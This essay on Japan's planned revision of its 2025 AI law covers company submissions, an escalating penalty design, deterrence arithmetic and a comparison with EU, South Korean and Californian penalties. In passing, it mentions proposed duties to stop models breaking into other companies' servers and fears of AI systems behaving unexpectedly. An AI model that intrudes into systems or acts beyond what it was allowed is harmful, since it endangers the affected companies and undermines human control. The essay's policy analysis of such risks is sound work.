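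Some members also worried about going too far, warning that companies would hold back if they could not tell whether the rules applied to them, and that Japanese companies would carry the whole burden if the government could not enforce the rules abroad.

The officials who drafted the first proposal sorted AI into four categories, based on whether a model was highly capable and whether it posed one of a few specific risks. They proposed new legal duties only for highly capable models that posed those risks. Existing laws and guidelines would continue to cover the other three categories.

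The group's outline of November 18 disclosed that the government had carried out investigations under Article 16 of the 2025 law and that some companies had not cooperated, according to 日本時事新聞's *AI法見直しの骨子案、罰則は報告や命令に従わない場合に限る 海外事業者も対象* (2026). The outline does not identify the companies or the investigations.

That omission matters for judging whether shame works. Companies had apparently failed to meet their one legal duty, and the government was already describing this in a public document. If it had ever meant to use publicity against AI companies, this was an obvious time to name them. Officials may have doubted their authority to publish the names, or wanted to keep the companies talking to them. Either way, they asked for penalties without first trying publicity, the sanction that the law's supporters had expected to make companies comply.

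### What the companies asked for

On November 11, the group heard from the telecoms company NTT, the AI developers Sakana AI and SB Intuitions, and the American labs Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. The Cabinet Office withheld OpenAI's and Sakana AI's submissions from the public, so outsiders cannot compare what OpenAI asked for with its conduct after the Hugging Face break-in.

Anthropic told the group that developers' voluntary efforts were "insufficient". It supported clear rules and government supervision for developers of the most advanced models, with legal duties such as reporting serious incidents and publishing a risk report every six months. It also asked that one evaluation and one report be enough to satisfy several countries.

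When a company says its industry's promises are not enough, it is in one sense arguing against its own interest, since the rules would bind it too. But Anthropic already does much of what it proposed, so a binding rule would require more change from its rivals. The proposal also fits Anthropic's retreat from pledges to pause on its own, which left it with a reason to want commitments that its competitors could not ignore.

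Google asked Japan to avoid a rigid approach and any duties that apply before a model's release. If Japan did require incident reports, Google wanted them limited mainly to incidents that had caused serious damage in Japan. Such a rule would not have covered the Hugging Face break-in, whose victim was not Japanese, or near misses anywhere. Google also wanted the same safety standards for every provider, regardless of its size, its home country, or whether it published its models for download.

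SB Intuitions, part of the SoftBank group, raised the Japanese companies' main concern, which was that domestic companies would bear the costs alone if the rules did not apply to services that foreign companies supply from servers abroad.

The outline accommodates much of this. It would cover foreign services that have a certain level of use in Japan, avoid duplicating other countries' reporting rules and protect trade secrets. It differs from Google's position on near misses, because the government wants information when serious harm might occur as well as when it has occurred.

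### Penalties for refusing, not for being careless

On November 27 the government's AI strategy panel outlined the bill. Providers of advanced AI would have to take safety measures and report serious incidents. For example, they would have to make their models refuse questions about cyberattack methods and making biological weapons, and prevent the models from breaking into other companies' servers, according to *日本拟修改人工智能法* (2026), a summary of a Kyodo News report by the Chinese technology site IT之家. The duties would not apply to people who only use AI.

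Enforcement would escalate in steps, as in the pyramid that Ayres and Braithwaite described. If the government found a company's measures inadequate, it would first recommend improvements, then issue an order, and punish the company only if it disobeyed the order. It would also penalize a company for refusing to provide a report it had demanded. The working group called these penalties "indirect" because they would punish a company for defying officials rather than for building or running AI carelessly.

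The government has yet to submit the bill to parliament, and the size of the penalties is uncertain. *Japan Gives Its AI Law Teeth* (Faisal, 2026), a technology blog post, reports fines of up to 100 million yen (about $628,000) for disobeying an order, prison terms of up to a year and on-site inspections. Neither Jiji's English report nor IT之家's summary of Kyodo's report gives an amount, so the figure needs to be checked against the bill.

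If it is right, the fine would hardly matter to the companies it targets. OpenAI's revenue is running at about $50 billion a year, so it takes in 100 million yen in less than seven minutes. A prison term would be a more serious threat to a manager, because the company cannot serve it for them, but prosecutors would find it hard to impose on someone who lives in California.

The indirect design weakens deterrence further. Suppose a company saves $2 billion by skipping a precaution, and officials find out a year later and recommend that it take the precaution. If the company complies, it owes no penalty and keeps the benefit of having put off the expense for a year. Until officials notice, the bill gives the company no more financial reason to be careful than the 2025 law did.

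The orders could still do more than the fines. A company that wants to keep operating in Japan might obey an order whatever the penalty, and an order issued before anyone is hurt avoids the delay that made liability so weak against DuPont. The government can issue such an order only if it knows about the danger, so the reporting duty is the most valuable part of the bill. A refusal would become an offence, and a company that ignored officials could no longer call it a difference of opinion.

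It is less clear whether customers would learn anything. Shapira's argument that law shapes reputation depends on investigators' findings becoming public, and the outline promises to respect the secrecy of how companies develop their models. The government could learn a lot about a lab while its Japanese customers still know little.

### How other countries' penalties compare

Japan's working group compared its plans with the European Union's AI Act, which applies directly in all member states, and with state laws in the United States. South Korea is also comparable because, like Japan, it set out mainly to promote the AI industry.

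| Law | What a regulator can punish | Largest penalty | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan, 2025 Act | Nothing | None | In full force since September 2025 |
| Japan, planned revision | Ignoring a demand for a report or an order | Reportedly 100 million yen (about $628,000), or a year in prison for individuals | Government still drafting the bill |
| South Korea, AI Basic Act | Certain breaches, such as not telling users that they are dealing with AI | 30 million won (about $20,000) | In force since January 2026, with at least a year's grace on fines |
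| European Union, AI Act, general-purpose models | Breaking the duties themselves | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher | Commission able to fine since August 2026 |
| California, frontier AI law | Breaches such as failing to report an incident or to follow the company's own published safety framework | $1 million per violation | In force since January 2026 |

The European maximum is far larger than the rest. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, 3% is $1.5 billion, about 2,400 times the reported Japanese fine. In the running example, where a company saves $2 billion by cutting a corner, the European fine would offset three-quarters of the saving, so it would deter the company only if lost customers cost it the rest. The Japanese fine would offset about 0.03%.

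California's law punishes large developers that break their own published safety frameworks, and Japan's planned law has no direct equivalent. The California rule lets the state enforce promises that companies made for the sake of their reputations. The maximum fine is small for a frontier lab, but a finding that a company broke its own promise could also damage its reputation.

The laws also differ in which models they cover. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses a systemic risk if its training used at least $10^{25}$ computing operations, and California's threshold is $10^{26}$. Members of Japan's group doubted that computing power alone would remain a good guide, because developers need less of it over time to reach the same ability. They suggested also measuring what models can do. The outline leaves the threshold undecided.

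South Korea's penalties are too small and too recent to show much about deterrence. Because the grace period is still running, its companies have had a legal duty but faced no fines for almost a year, which is close to the situation in Japan.

### Why Japan changed course

The companies' refusal to cooperate is evidence, though not proof, that shame failed in the country where it should have worked best. The companies also had reason to expect tougher rules, because the Act requires the government to review it. If a legal duty, public opinion and the threat of later regulation together did not make them answer questions, fear of disgrace alone would probably have done less.

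But the government never published a list of those companies, so their customers could not react. The order was the opposite in the pachinko case, where officials named businesses first and lawmakers added fines afterwards. "Some companies" could mean two out of three or two out of fifty, and without the total it is unclear whether the guidance regime mostly worked.

Others may argue that soft law failed only with foreign companies, which are outside the Japanese networks of banks, ministries and business associations where a bad reputation damages a company. Haley's account of ostracism would predict this. According to Jiji's *Japan to Revise AI Law to Introduce Penalties*, the bill appears to be aimed at OpenAI and Anthropic. The month that article was published, the government said it wanted to be able to deal with malicious companies that refuse to consult it, according to IT之家's *日本政府考虑对前沿AI失控行为设立处罚措施，拟修订法律应对拒不配合的恶意企业*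 (2026).

The evidence for this is weaker than it appears. Almost all of the most capable models come from abroad, so any law about such models would mainly affect foreign companies, even if Japanese companies were equally uncooperative. The working group did not disclose the nationality of the companies that refused. One of the foreign companies, Anthropic, asked for binding rules. A fair test would compare how often Japanese and foreign companies answered the same Article 16 requests, and the government has the records to make that comparison.

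The change of aim best explains the timing and scope. The group justified the new duties by citing fears since early 2026 that criminals would use AI for cyberattacks or for chemical, biological and nuclear terrorism, or that AI systems would behave unexpectedly. It wrote that regulating AI development and use as such would be inappropriate, and that the basic policy of promoting AI did not need to change. The government also kept three of the four boxes under existing laws and guidelines, which it would have had no reason to do if it had lost faith in soft law generally.

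The group relied on its experience under Article 16 to argue that the duties need penalties, since new dangers alone do not explain the need for them. The same refusals to answer became less acceptable as the stakes rose, because officials could tolerate an unanswered question about a copyright dispute more easily than one about a model that might break into a power company.

The narrow scope leaves out sexualized images of real people, which are neither cyberattacks nor weapons, so a case like Grok's would probably still fall under existing laws and the 2025 AI Promotion Act. Prosecutors could pursue the people who made the images if they had committed a crime, but under the Act officials could only ask the company that supplied the tool to improve it.
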